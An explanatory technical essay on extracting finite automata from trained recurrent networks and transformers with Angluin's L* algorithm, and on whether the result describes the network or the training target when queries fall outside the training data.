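# What an extracted automaton means when the network is queried far outside its training data

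## How L* questions a trained network, and which strings it asks about

Automaton extraction methods turn a trained neural network into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. Their appeal is that an automaton with three or ten states fits on a page and is easy to follow, while a trained network is a large collection of real numbers. Researchers have extracted automata since the 1990s, mostly from recurrent neural networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers, called the state vector, from each step to the next. The early methods divided the space of state vectors into regions, treated each region as a state, and traced which regions led to which.

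Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton by asking a "teacher" questions about it, and they used the trained network as the teacher. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, later did the same with transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

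L* chooses strings to fill gaps in its observation table, regardless of what the network saw in training, and the network labels all of them. Parts of the finished automaton can therefore depend on labels that training never shaped, and it is then unclear what those parts describe. On the *network reading*, the automaton describes the network, including any strange labels. On the *target reading*, it recovers the target, which is the language or automaton that generated the training labels. On the *arbitrary reading*, the parts that depend on unfamiliar strings are accidents of training. If a network labels every string exactly as the target does, the network and target readings give the same automaton. How often these two readings can differ depends on which strings L* asks about and how many of them resemble the training data.

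### Finite automata and acceptors

A deterministic finite automaton has an alphabet Σ of symbols, a finite set Q of states, a start state, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The automaton begins in the start state and applies δ once for each symbol in a string. It accepts the string if the last state is in F and rejects it otherwise. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

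The language (01)* over the alphabet {0, 1} contains every string made of zero or more repetitions of 01: the empty string, 01, 0101 and so on. Adriaensen and Maene use the same language, reading 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. Its smallest automaton has three states. A 0 leads from the accepting start state to a waiting state, which rejects, and a 1 leads back to the start. Any other move, such as a 1 at the beginning or a second 0 in a row, leads to a *dead state*, a rejecting state that no further input can leave.

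Adriaensen and Maene call the dead state a garbage state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, call such states sink reject states and omit them from their diagrams for clarity, so a diagram with two circles may represent an automaton with three states. This convention is reasonable, but it hides the part of the automaton where problems with unfamiliar strings are concentrated.

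An *acceptor* is a network that labels each finite string over its alphabet "accept" or "reject". A recurrent acceptor starts from a fixed state vector, updates it once per symbol, and applies a classifier to the last vector. It is a deterministic state machine, though it may have infinitely many states. A transformer has no running state and computes its label from the whole string at once. Adriaensen and Maene put a special start symbol before every string so that their transformers have an output even for the empty string.

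An acceptor labels every string it is given. For example, 1101 is not a word of (01)* and cannot be extended into one, but the acceptor still labels it, using the same arithmetic that it uses for 0101. L* receives only the label and has no access to the network's *mechanism*, meaning the internal states and steps by which the network produces its labels.

### The two kinds of query

L* needs a teacher that can answer two types of query. The teacher answers a *membership query* by giving the label of one string. It answers an *equivalence query* by confirming a proposed automaton or returning a *counterexample*, a string on which the automaton and the teacher disagree. Angluin calls a teacher that can answer both types a *minimally adequate teacher*.

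Neither type of query is enough alone. Easwaran's (2005) review, *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, reports that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a fixed sample of labelled strings is NP-complete, so in practice no known method scales. Learning from membership queries alone is also hard, because some automata have states that a learner is very unlikely to find. With both types, L* finds the exact automaton in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. This guarantee assumes that the language is regular and that the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly.

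Running the network on a string and reading off the label answers a membership query exactly. Equivalence queries can only be approximated, since nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues do this by grouping the network's state vectors into a finite number of regions, which gives a second, rough automaton, and exploring it alongside the one L* proposes. Where the two disagree on a string, they check the network's label. If L*'s automaton is wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and they refine it. A simpler method that needs less computation is to draw random strings and look for one on which the network and L*'s automaton disagree.

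Under both schemes, a counterexample is always genuine because the network has labelled the string. Acceptance of a proposed automaton is less conclusive. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either one matches the network.

### The observation table

L* is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. An automaton can send two prefixes u and v to the same state if the strings uw and vw have the same label for every suffix w. If uw and vw have different labels for some suffix w, the automaton must send u and v to different states. A language is regular exactly when this rule sorts all prefixes into finitely many groups, and its smallest automaton has one state per group.

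In (01)*, the prefixes 0 and 010 are equivalent because each needs a 1 next. The prefixes 1, 00 and 110 are also equivalent because no suffix can turn any of them into a word of the language. The prefixes 0 and 1 are both rejected strings, but the suffix 1 distinguishes them, since 01 is in the language and 11 is not.

No algorithm can try every suffix, so L* keeps a finite set S of prefixes and a finite set E of suffixes. Both sets initially contain only the empty string. The *observation table* has one row for each prefix in S, one more for each extension of such a prefix by a single symbol, and one column for each suffix in E. The cell in row s and column e holds the label of the string se, which L* obtains by a membership query. L* treats two prefixes with identical rows as the same state unless a suffix later added to E gives them different labels.

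L* can read an automaton off the table only once the table is closed and consistent. The table is *closed* if every one-symbol extension of a prefix in S has the same row as some prefix in S. Otherwise, an arrow would point to a state that does not exist yet. It is *consistent* if any two prefixes in S with equal rows still have equal rows after both are extended by the same symbol. Otherwise, a single state would have two conflicting arrows for one symbol.

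"L* Algorithm", a short write-up of the 1987 procedure, describes how L* repairs its table. If an extension keeps the table from being closed, L* adds that extension to S. If the table is not consistent, L* adds to E a suffix that distinguishes the two prefixes with equal rows. Once both conditions hold, the distinct rows in S become the states, symbol a leads from the state for the row of s to the state for the row of sa, and the column for the empty suffix shows which states accept. Easwaran presents the proof that the resulting automaton agrees with every cell of the table and that no automaton with fewer states does. L* then makes its equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills the new cells, and repeats the process.

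For any language with a dead state, L* has to query strings that begin with a dead prefix, meaning one that no suffix can complete to a string in the language. The transition function must be defined for every state and symbol, including the symbols that lead to the dead state, and L* is not given the dead prefixes in advance. In (01)*, for example, it has to learn that 1 is dead. When the row of a dead prefix differs from the row of every prefix in S, closedness requires adding that prefix to S. L* must then query the prefix followed by each symbol of the alphabet, and each of those strings followed by every suffix in E.

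Even then, the dead state remains a conjecture. A state is dead only if no continuation leads to acceptance, and L* has tested only the continuations in its table.

### A complete run on (01)*

Suppose a network labels every string correctly for (01)*, and we run L* on it. L* first queries the empty string, which the network accepts, and 0 and 1, which it rejects. The rejecting row matches no row in S, so the table is not closed. L* therefore adds 0 to S and queries 00 (reject) and 01 (accept).

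After five queries, the table is closed and consistent. It has two distinct rows, "accept" and "reject", so the first hypothesis has two states. Both symbols lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one. From the rejecting state, a 0 stays there and a 1 returns to the accepting state. This automaton correctly accepts 01 but wrongly accepts 11, because L* has so far treated the prefixes 0 and 1 as the same. The string 11 is the only counterexample of up to two symbols, so a teacher that returns the shortest counterexample must return it.

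L* adds the prefixes 1 and 11 to S, which brings in the strings 10, 11, 110 and 111, all rejected. Now 0 and 1 have equal rows while 01 and 11 do not, so the table is inconsistent. L* adds the suffix 1 to E and fills the new column, for which it needs the labels of 001, 011, 101, 1101 and 1111. The network rejects all five. The finished table is this:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
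|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | start |
| 0 | reject | accept | waiting |
| 1 | reject | reject | dead |
| 11 | reject | reject | dead |
| 00 | reject | reject | dead |
| 01 | accept | reject | start |
| 10 | reject | reject | dead |
| 110 | reject | reject | dead |
| 111 | reject | reject | dead |

Three distinct rows give three states, and the arrows match those of the correct automaton, so the second equivalence query succeeds. The 18 cells contain 14 distinct strings, because a few strings appear both as a prefix and as a shorter prefix followed by 1. In order of length, they are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 001, 011, 101, 110, 111, 1101 and 1111.

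Of these strings, only the empty string, 0 and 01 can begin a word of the language. The network's answers on the other eleven still matter, because L* adds the dead state only after the network rejects the string 11. The first hypothesis accepts 11, so if the network had accepted it too, there would have been no error there to correct.

The list of strings depends on choices made during the run. If L* adds 1 to S at the first step instead of 0, its first hypothesis accepts only the empty string, the shortest counterexample is 01, and the run again takes 14 strings, nine of them hopeless. L* can also use less of each counterexample. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014) credits Rivest and Schapire with discovering that one well-chosen suffix of the counterexample is enough for progress, and the appendix to the 2018 paper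 by Weiss and colleagues describes a form of L* that adds just one suffix. On the run above, with 0 added first, that form needs 11 strings, eight of them still hopeless.

### What the training data contained

Whether L*'s queries cause a problem depends on the procedure that generated the training set. An *off-distribution string* is one that this procedure would never or almost never produce. A string can be off-distribution because of its length, its pattern or a prefix that the procedure cannot generate.

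A string can differ from the training data in its length, which is the familiar case, or in its pattern. If a network has trained on strings of up to 32 symbols, a string of 200 is new to it, even if that string is just 01 repeated a hundred times. Correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training is called *length generalization*. A string can also be within the training lengths but arranged in a way that training practically never produced. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on balanced parentheses nested up to 11 deep, in strings of up to 73 or 81 symbols. Twelve opening brackets followed by twelve closing ones make a string of only 24 symbols, but its nesting is deeper than any in training.

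An impossible beginning is a prefix that no word in the target language has, like the 1 in 1101. Whether a beginning is impossible depends on the target language, so a string that has one is off-distribution only if the training set lacks such strings, and many training sets contain plenty of them.

The published experiments differ a good deal on this point:

| Training set | Where the strings come from | Lengths | Strings with an impossible beginning |
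|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018, small regular languages | uniform draws at each length, accepted and rejected balanced where possible | 0 to 22, or 1 to 26 | many |
| Weiss and colleagues, extended version, small regular languages | random walks through the target automaton that tend to put off irreversible steps | 1 to 100 | present, but they go wrong late |
| Weiss and colleagues, parentheses and email addresses | a purpose-built generator for accepted strings; rejected ones include altered copies of these | up to 81 and up to 34 | those that the alterations happen to create |
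| Adriaensen and Maene, main experiments | random walks that favour the less visited states | 32 | many |
| Adriaensen and Maene, positive examples only | the same, with the dead state removed and only accepted strings kept | 32 | none |

The labels also differ. For the small regular languages in the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained the network on the correct label of every prefix of every string, so a string of 100 symbols gave a hundred labelled examples. For parentheses and email addresses, they used only the label of the full string. The kind of transformer Adriaensen and Maene use also trains on every prefix, because it learns from its output at each position.

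The 2018 training sets show how thorough the coverage can be. One of the benchmark languages is (10)*, the mirror image of the example above. Its training set holds 613 strings, only eight of which are in the language. That total equals all 63 binary strings of up to five symbols plus 50 strings at each of the 11 longer lengths. If the set was built that way, it contains every string that L* would query in the mirrored run, each with its correct label. The hopeless strings are then ordinary training examples, and the network's response to them is not arbitrary.

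Positive-only training is the opposite extreme. The language (01)* has only one word of 32 symbols, so a set of accepted strings of that length is just copies of one string. Its prefixes are the empty string, 0, 01, 010 and so on. Of the 14 strings in the run, training covers the same three that can begin a word and none of the other 11. Adriaensen and Maene point out more generally that a prefix that reaches the dead state never occurs in an accepted string, so training on accepted strings alone never includes one. In a language without a dead state, the prefixes of accepted strings can include every shorter string, even rejected ones, and positive-only training leaves no such gap.

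### Two extrapolations

Two separate extrapolations occur between the training data and the finished automaton. The *network's extrapolation* is the label the network gives to an off-distribution string when L* or anyone else queries it. The *learner's extrapolation* is the label the finished automaton gives to a string that L* never queried.

Imagine two networks that have trained on the accepted strings of (01)* alone. One labels every string correctly. The other accepts a string if it is empty or ends in 1, and rejects it otherwise. On every prefix of every word of the language the two agree with each other and with the target, so no amount of such training data can tell them apart. L* can, at once. From the second network it gets "accept" for the string 1 where the first gave "reject", and after five queries it proposes an automaton with two states and no dead state. That automaton is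 exactly right about the second network, and no counterexample exists. The difference between three states and two comes entirely from the network's extrapolation. (The second network is an invention, but Adriaensen and Maene extracted automata without a dead state from real transformers that had trained on positive examples.)

L* extrapolates when its automaton labels strings that are missing from the table. L* never queried 0101, but the automaton accepts it because the rows for the empty string and for 01 matched and L* merged them. Since 0101 is as typical of the training data as a string can be, only L* is extrapolating here. L* did query 11, but if the network was trained only on positive examples, its label for that string is pure extrapolation by the network. Both kinds of extrapolation occur with 11111. L* never queried it, and the automaton's "reject" generalizes from the network's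 labels for 1, 11, 111 and 1111, which may themselves have no support in the training data.

A label that the network produces is true of the network even when it disagrees with the target, but the learner's extrapolation from those labels can be wrong about the network. Suppose a network matches (01)* everywhere, except that it also accepts any string made up only of six or more 1s. L* would make the same 14 queries and reach the same three states, and the error would remain unless the equivalence query returned 111111 or a longer string of 1s.

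Researchers measure this kind of error by *fidelity*, the share of strings drawn from a stated distribution that the automaton and network classify the same way. Some distributions make the figure nearly meaningless. The language (01)* contains only one of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, so an automaton that rejects everything would agree with a correct network on 99.9% of uniform random draws of that length. Weiss and colleagues report agreement on both random strings and the training set, which is a much harder test for some languages.

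### How long the queries get

L* does not query strings of thousands of symbols, which would put most of its queries off-distribution by length alone. The procedure in "L* Algorithm" lets us calculate an upper bound on query length. Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the teacher's language and m the length of the longest counterexample.

- A counterexample puts prefixes of at most m symbols into S. Each repair for closedness adds a prefix at most one symbol longer than the longest so far. Each such repair also creates a new distinct row, and there can be at most n distinct rows, so there are at most n − 1 repairs. The longest prefix in S has at most m + n − 1 symbols.
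- Each repair for consistency adds a suffix at most one symbol longer than the longest so far, and also splits one row into two. The longest suffix in E has at most n − 1 symbols.
- A query consists of a prefix from S, at most one extra symbol, and a suffix from E. Its length is at most (m + n − 1) + 1 + (n − 1), which is m + 2n − 1.

This is the standard bound for Angluin's algorithm, and it is loose. The two kinds of repair can produce at most n − 1 new rows between them, so counting them together lowers the bound to m + n. In the run on (01)*, which had three states and a counterexample of two symbols, the two bounds are seven and five symbols, and the longest queries had four.

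In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random ten-state automata over a three-letter alphabet. For the largest networks, with a hidden size of 500, the extracted automata averaged 10.0 states, and no counterexample had more than nine symbols. This held for both recurrent architectures they tried, with ten networks of each. The bound on query length is then 9 + 20 − 1 = 28 symbols, or 19 by the tighter count. The training strings had up to 100 symbols, with a label at every prefix. With lengths spread evenly from 1 to 100, about 3,650 of the 5,000 training strings had at least 28 symbols, so the network was trained on many strings as long as any L* could query.

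Most strings of 28 symbols were absent from training, since there are some 23 trillion of them over three letters. But off-distribution is defined by the kind of string, and a new string can still be of a kind well represented in training. Among the shortest strings, few were new at all. Only 2,187 strings of seven symbols exist, and about 4,700 training strings passed through that length, though they were not spread evenly over the possibilities. L* can therefore seldom have queried anything off-distribution in this experiment, so the automaton's agreement with the target is unsurprising.

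The bound covers only L*'s own membership queries. The search for counterexamples also runs strings through the network, and these have no such bound, although the random strings that Weiss and colleagues added to that search had at most ten symbols. The bound also rises with n, the number of states needed to describe the network, which may be far more than the target has. For networks with a hidden size of 50 on the same ten-state task, the extracted automata averaged 68 states for one architecture and 76 for the other. Most of these extractions ended because they reached the 30-second time limit.

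Even short queries can begin in ways that no string in the language does. In the run on (01)*, L* queried strings of at most four symbols, while the training strings had 32. With positive-only training, 11 of its 14 queries were still off-distribution.

A large alphabet has a similar effect. L* must try every symbol from every state, so its workload grows with the alphabet. According to *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, the most efficient successors of L* still need on the order of kn² + n log m queries, where k is the number of symbols. Training data is harder to extend to cover a large alphabet. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on simple email addresses over 38 symbols, using 40,000 training strings. That alphabet has 54,872 strings of length three alone, so the training set could not have included them all.

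The structure of the addresses makes the problem worse. The generator ended every valid address in .com, in .net, or in .co. followed by two letters, so only c or n can follow the dot after the domain name. L* has to query the other 36 symbols there too. Training covered these invalid symbols only where an altered or random string happened to contain one, and because the network learned only from labels on full strings, an invalid symbol in the middle of a longer string never received its own label.

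## The case that the automaton describes the network itself

The view that the automaton describes the network itself rests on a definition. An acceptor labels every finite string, so the strings it accepts form a language, whether or not anyone intended it. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) defines the network's language as exactly this set. The network's label for a string therefore determines whether that string belongs to the network's language, even if the label is wrong for the target language.

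On this definition, the goal of extraction does not involve the target. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) look for an automaton that is "approximately correct with respect to an artificial neural network". Weiss and colleagues look for one that is "observably equivalent" to the network, and they call matching its language exactly a much harder task. Mayr gives practical reasons for leaving the target out: whoever studies the network may not know the target or have the training data. A high test score does not show which language the network learned, since some networks with 100% accuracy on very large test sets still misclassify random strings.

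Weiss and colleagues add that labels from the network justify every state in the final automaton. The network's behaviour is therefore at least as complicated as the automaton. It may be more complicated, because the automaton can still lack necessary states.

The email network from the previous section scored 100% on its training strings and on 2,000 test strings, but Weiss and colleagues quickly found that it accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. If the automaton is meant to describe the network, it has to accept these strings too. But L* never produced a good automaton for this network. The last one it proposed within the 400-second limit had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to random. It described the network poorly even though every label L* had received was true of the network.

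### Matching labels and matching state dynamics

In its weak form, the network reading is that the automaton and the network give the same labels. The strong form adds that the automaton describes the network's state dynamics, meaning how its state vector changes as it reads each symbol. Weiss and colleagues use the stronger wording when they describe their result as an automaton "describing the state dynamics of a given RNN" (recurrent neural network).

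For a recurrent acceptor, perfect agreement on labels would imply a version of the strong claim. Suppose the smallest automaton for some language agrees with the network on every finite string. We can then map each state vector the network can reach to the automaton state that the same string reaches. If two strings u and v lead to the same vector, the network must give uw and vw the same label for every suffix w. The automaton gives them the same labels too, and because it is the smallest, u and v must reach the same state in it. Each vector therefore maps to exactly one state, and the mapping preserves both labels and transitions.

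This is only a weak sense of "describes", because the vectors assigned to one state could be scattered across the space and share nothing but the labels that follow from them. The argument also fails for transformers, which have no running state. Adriaensen and Maene treat the activations just before the transformer's output layer as its state. They describe the transformer as computing in one pass the state an automaton would reach after reading the whole string.

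One comparison by Weiss and colleagues suggests that matching a network's labels is weak evidence for the strong claim. They trained 40 recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs) on random automata with ten states and ten letters. The networks learned poorly, with average test accuracies between 0.74 and 0.79. For LSTMs with a hidden size of 50, L*'s automaton matched the network on 90% of training strings after 1,000 seconds. The second automaton, which the method builds from regions of the state vectors, follows the state dynamics more directly but matched the network on only 66%. Testing the strong claim requires evidence from inside the network, so the experiments below concern the weak one.

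### The comparison with 180 networks

Weiss and colleagues tested fidelity on 180 recurrent networks. They generated 30 random automata, ten each with five states and three letters, five states and five letters, and ten states and three letters. For each automaton they trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. They gave each extraction 30 seconds and used the latest automaton proposed if it had not finished. They then compared each extracted automaton with its network on the network's training set and on 1,000 random words at each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000.

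The results are averages over 18 groups of ten networks. In 14 groups, test accuracy was 1.00 and fidelity was 1.00 at every length. In two groups with a test accuracy of 0.99, fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00. In the last two, it fell as low as 0.88. The longest words were ten times as long as any training string and far longer than any word L* queried, and for most of these networks L*'s extrapolation held up even at that length.

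A second experiment shows how hard the test was to pass. The researchers repeated the extractions on the same networks without two safeguards against stopping too early: a finer first division of the state vectors and a check of 100 short random strings before accepting an automaton.

| Group of ten networks | Network's test accuracy | Fidelity with safeguards (average states) | Fidelity without safeguards (average states) |
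|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, hidden size 500, ten-state targets | 1.00 | 1.00 (10.0) | 0.54–0.55 (1.7) |
| GRU, hidden size 500, five states and five letters | 1.00 | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.74–0.75 (1.8) |
| LSTM, hidden size 50, ten-state targets | 0.91 | 0.88–0.92 (67.8) | 0.65–0.66 (15.8) |
| GRU, hidden size 50, ten-state targets | 0.94 | 0.92–0.97 (76.2) | 0.54–0.56 (1.7) |

A fidelity of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because an automaton with one or two states can score 0.74. Without the safeguards, the method accepted automata that clearly did not match the networks they were extracted from, even when those networks had perfect test scores. It usually accepted them in well under a second.

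Random words are also a poor test of rare behaviour. If no disagreement appears in 1,000 draws, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 0.3%, but only for words drawn the same way. Suppose one letter out of three leads to a dead state from every live state of an automaton. A uniformly random word of 50 symbols then avoids the dead state with probability (2/3)^50, less than two in a billion, so random words of that length would test almost nothing except the dead state.

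The GRUs in the second row of the table show that such a test can miss a whole state. Their targets all had five states, but the extracted automata averaged 4.9, so at least one had fewer than five. That automaton cannot have the same language as its target, so the network must disagree with the automaton or the target on some string, even though both average scores are 1.00.

When a network has learned the target, the experiment cannot show whether the extracted automaton describes the network or the target, because the target would score just as well. Imperfect networks are more informative, because an extracted automaton could describe them better than the target does. A network's test accuracy is also the target's fidelity to the network on the test set. For the GRUs in the last row, the target's fidelity is 0.94 on the test set, and the extracted automata's is 0.93 on the training set.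 For the LSTMs above them, the figures are 0.91 and 0.89. The two sets are different samples of the same kind of string, so the small gaps mean little, but the extracted automata show no visible improvement over the target despite having roughly 60 more states.

The 40 poorly trained networks give more support to the view that the automaton describes the network itself. After 1,000 seconds, the automata's average fidelity on the training sets was between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type and size of network, while the networks' test accuracies were 0.74 to 0.79. The gap would be smaller if both were measured on the training strings and the networks fitted the target better on those than on the test strings, as they may have.

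### An exact Parity machine for networks that fail at Parity

The main objection to the view that the automaton describes the network itself is that L* can return a clean automaton that is badly wrong about the network. The Parity language contains every binary string with an odd number of 1s. Its automaton has two states, even and odd. Each 1 switches between them, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged.

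Adriaensen and Maene trained three small transformers to track this state on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. On the last ten positions of the test strings, accuracy averaged 0.458, no better than guessing. On average, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. Yet for two of the three, L* returned exactly the two-state Parity machine, in less than a quarter of a second.

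L* needs only five labels to do this. The empty string, 0 and 11 are even, and 1 and 10 are odd. These labels give a closed and consistent table, from which L* builds the Parity machine. The researchers also supplied every string of three symbols as a starting example, and the equivalence check explored further strings, starting with short ones. In these two runs the networks must have answered every such query correctly, since any wrong answer would have been a counterexample. The machine's labels for strings of 100 symbols are the learner's extrapolation.

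Over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on 0.496 of the last ten positions, while the networks' accuracy was 0.458. In two runs the extracted machine was exactly the Parity machine, so its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. The difference must therefore come from the third run, in which L* reached the 30-second limit and returned a larger machine. That machine agreed with its network on about 11 percentage points more of the positions than the Parity machine would have. The paper does not give figures for single runs, but the two exact Parity machines can have agreed with their networks on an average of at most 0.69 of the positions, which would require the third network to disagree with Parity everywhere.

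Adriaensen and Maene call their method faithful because it recovered the correct automaton whenever the transformer had learned the language. That result is useful, but when the transformer has learned the language, the automaton that describes the network is the same as the one that describes the target language. In the Parity runs the two differ, and L* returned the target automaton twice.

A case in their positive-only experiments supports the view that the automaton describes the network. Three transformers trained only on strings of 1s scored 0.000 on the last ten positions of test strings that mixed 0s and 1s. The extracted machines had no dead state, so they accepted every string, and their agreement with the networks on those positions was 1.000. The test strings differed from the training data in both length and pattern. L* succeeded because the networks treated a 0 the same way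 in short and long strings, so their answers on short strings predicted their answers on long ones, which was not true on Parity.

### Labels that the analyst supplies

A different objection concerns language models, which learn to predict the next symbol and give no accept or reject label. Before L* can query one, somebody has to turn its predictions into labels. Weiss and colleagues do this with a threshold t between 0 and 1. Write P(a | u) for the probability that the model gives to symbol a after prefix u. The acceptor accepts a string w₁w₂…wₙ if it meets two conditions:

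- P(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁…wᵢ) ≥ t for every i from 0 to n − 1, so no symbol is too improbable where it occurs;
- P(end | w₁…wₙ) ≥ t, so stopping there is not too improbable either.

If the model's prediction for any symbol falls below t, the acceptor enters an added dead state and rejects every continuation, whatever the model predicts later. The construction therefore replaces the network's extrapolation with a fixed answer on exactly the strings where reading the automaton as a description of the network was supposed to be informative.

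The choice of t also changes the language. Raising it can remove strings but never add any. In an invented example, a model trained on words of (01)* gives a probability of 0.60 to a 0, 0.37 to stopping and 0.03 to a 1, both at the start and after each complete 01. After a 0 in one of these positions, it gives 0.980 to a 1, 0.015 to another 0 and 0.005 to stopping. With t = 0.05, the acceptor's language is exactly (01)*. With t = 0.5, it accepts nothing, since stopping is never probable enough. With t = 0.02, a 1 passes as the first symbol, so whether 11 is accepted depends on the model's predictions after an opening 1, although no training word begins with 1.

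Weiss and colleagues set the threshold t to 0.1 for one model and 0.01 for another, and they say that it needs tuning. The second model was trained on balanced strings with three kinds of bracket and three neutral letters. At any point in such a string, seven continuations are valid: three opening brackets, three letters, and either one closing bracket or the end. Seven probabilities cannot all exceed 1/7 (about 0.143), so with a higher t even a perfect model would reject some valid strings. With t = 0.01, the acceptor accepted the unbalanced string [([a]]) and rejected the empty string, which is balanced. The training strings had between 1 and 100 symbols, so none was empty.

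One defense is that the automaton describes the model, the threshold and the dead state together, which form a fully defined acceptor. That is correct, but it means that part of the automaton describes a choice the analyst made.

Analysts also supply labels even when the network can accept or reject strings itself. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines an existing method for extracting grammars of nested brackets, which labels every ill-formed string "reject" without querying the network. On a transformer trained on one kind of bracket, the method made 136 membership queries and returned exactly the grammar of balanced strings. The researchers then ran the transformer on the ill-formed strings from 78 of those queries, and it accepted 33 times.

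In another experiment, the learner received the transformer's real labels for ill-formed strings. It made 12,001 queries on such strings, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them. The extracted tree automaton, which is like a finite automaton but reads nested structures, grew from 2 states to 53. The learner chose its queries partly by following up earlier answers, so these figures do not estimate how often the transformer accepts ill-formed strings in general. They do show that the 2-state automaton described the transformer only on well-formed strings. In a control with 15 targets that reject all ill-formed strings, 24,228 such queries produced no acceptances.

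The same problem arises when the automaton is extracted from a stand-in for the original network. Adriaensen and Maene discuss a 2024 method by Zhang, Wei and Sun that trains a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. L* therefore receives the recurrent network's labels, which may differ from the transformer's outside the training distribution.

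### Would better equivalence checks help?

Someone who holds that the automaton describes the network can attribute the Parity result to the equivalence check, because longer test strings would almost certainly have exposed the error. If the network classifies half of all random 100-symbol strings correctly, ten such strings contain a counterexample with probability 99.9%.

Random checks can also come with a guarantee of the kind called "probably approximately correct". Choose a distribution over strings, a tolerated disagreement rate ε and a tolerated risk δ. In the version that da Silva and Yovine use, which samples trees instead of strings, the i-th equivalence query draws

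n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples. An automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the distribution passes n draws with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), or δ/2ⁱ. Over all the equivalence queries, these risks add up to no more than δ. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the first query needs about 1,200 samples, which is cheap for a small network.

The guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, and no distribution gives every finite string the same probability, because there are infinitely many strings. Under any distribution, the probability of drawing a string longer than N symbols shrinks towards zero as N grows. So for any ε, the automaton could be wrong about every string beyond some length and still pass. A check on strings of 100 symbols, which would have caught the Parity machines, would miss a network whose errors begin at 1,000 symbols.

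Targeted checks find more errors in an extracted automaton than random ones. Weiss and colleagues compared the two on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, giving each search 400 seconds. When the network's state vectors guided the search, L* produced automata that handled nesting eight deep, and the final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of training strings. With random search, the automata handled nesting at most two deep for a GRU and three deep for an LSTM, with agreement of 87% and 94%. Random search did worse because random strings over 28 symbols are hardly ever balanced and nested.

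Test strings chosen to find one kind of error can miss another. For the language model with three kinds of bracket, the researchers also tried checking automata only against strings of up to ten symbols that the model generated. The final automaton accepted ]]]}, which the model rejects. A model trained on balanced strings will seldom generate one that starts with a closing bracket, so this check had little chance of finding the error.

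Even when a check finds an error, L* may be unable to repair the automaton in reasonable time. When the researchers let the same model generate strings of up to 100 symbols, the first counterexample was 57 symbols long, and L* did not reach a second equivalence query within 400 seconds. For the poorly trained LSTMs with a hidden size of 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average automaton from 116 states to 810, but fidelity on words of 1,000 symbols rose only from 0.85 to 0.90. Weiss and colleagues also point out that some recurrent networks can count, so a network's language may not be regular, in which case no finite automaton would match the network on every string.

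## The case that the automaton recovers the rule behind the training data

L* returned the exact Parity automaton from transformers that fail at Parity. Anyone who wants the rule behind the training data would count that as a success, even though the automaton describes the networks badly. On this view, extraction is a way to learn a grammar from examples. A network trained on labelled strings approximates the target with some errors, and the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers leaves those errors out.

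L* needs a teacher that can label any string, and a fixed sample labels only the strings it contains. A network trained on that sample can label the others, but those labels are correct only where the network generalizes correctly.

### Automata that outperform their networks

Researchers made this case long before anyone used L* on networks. In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a trained network as a tool for finding an unknown grammar. A program generated a random ten-state automaton over the symbols 0 and 1, which the researchers did not look at. They trained four small recurrent networks on its labels for the first 1,000 strings, starting with the shortest. Three learned the whole training set.

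The researchers used the early extraction method of dividing the space of state vectors into regions, splitting each neuron's range into q equal intervals. Different values of q gave different automata, most with more than 100 states. The researchers chose the smallest and most frequent one, which had ten states and was exactly the hidden automaton. The networks misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, whereas the automaton makes no errors on strings of any length.

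An automaton can do better than its network because small deviations in the network's state vector can add up as it reads a string. The automaton is always in exactly one of its states, so it accumulates no such deviations. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. The average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6% on random strings of 100 symbols, although it was no higher at 1,000 symbols. With only 300 training strings, the error on the short strings rose to 9.7%.

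The extraction succeeded partly because the researchers preferred small automata. Omlin and Giles point out that a single network can yield several automata that all fit the training set perfectly. Choosing the smallest assumes that the target is small, and the network provides no evidence for that assumption.

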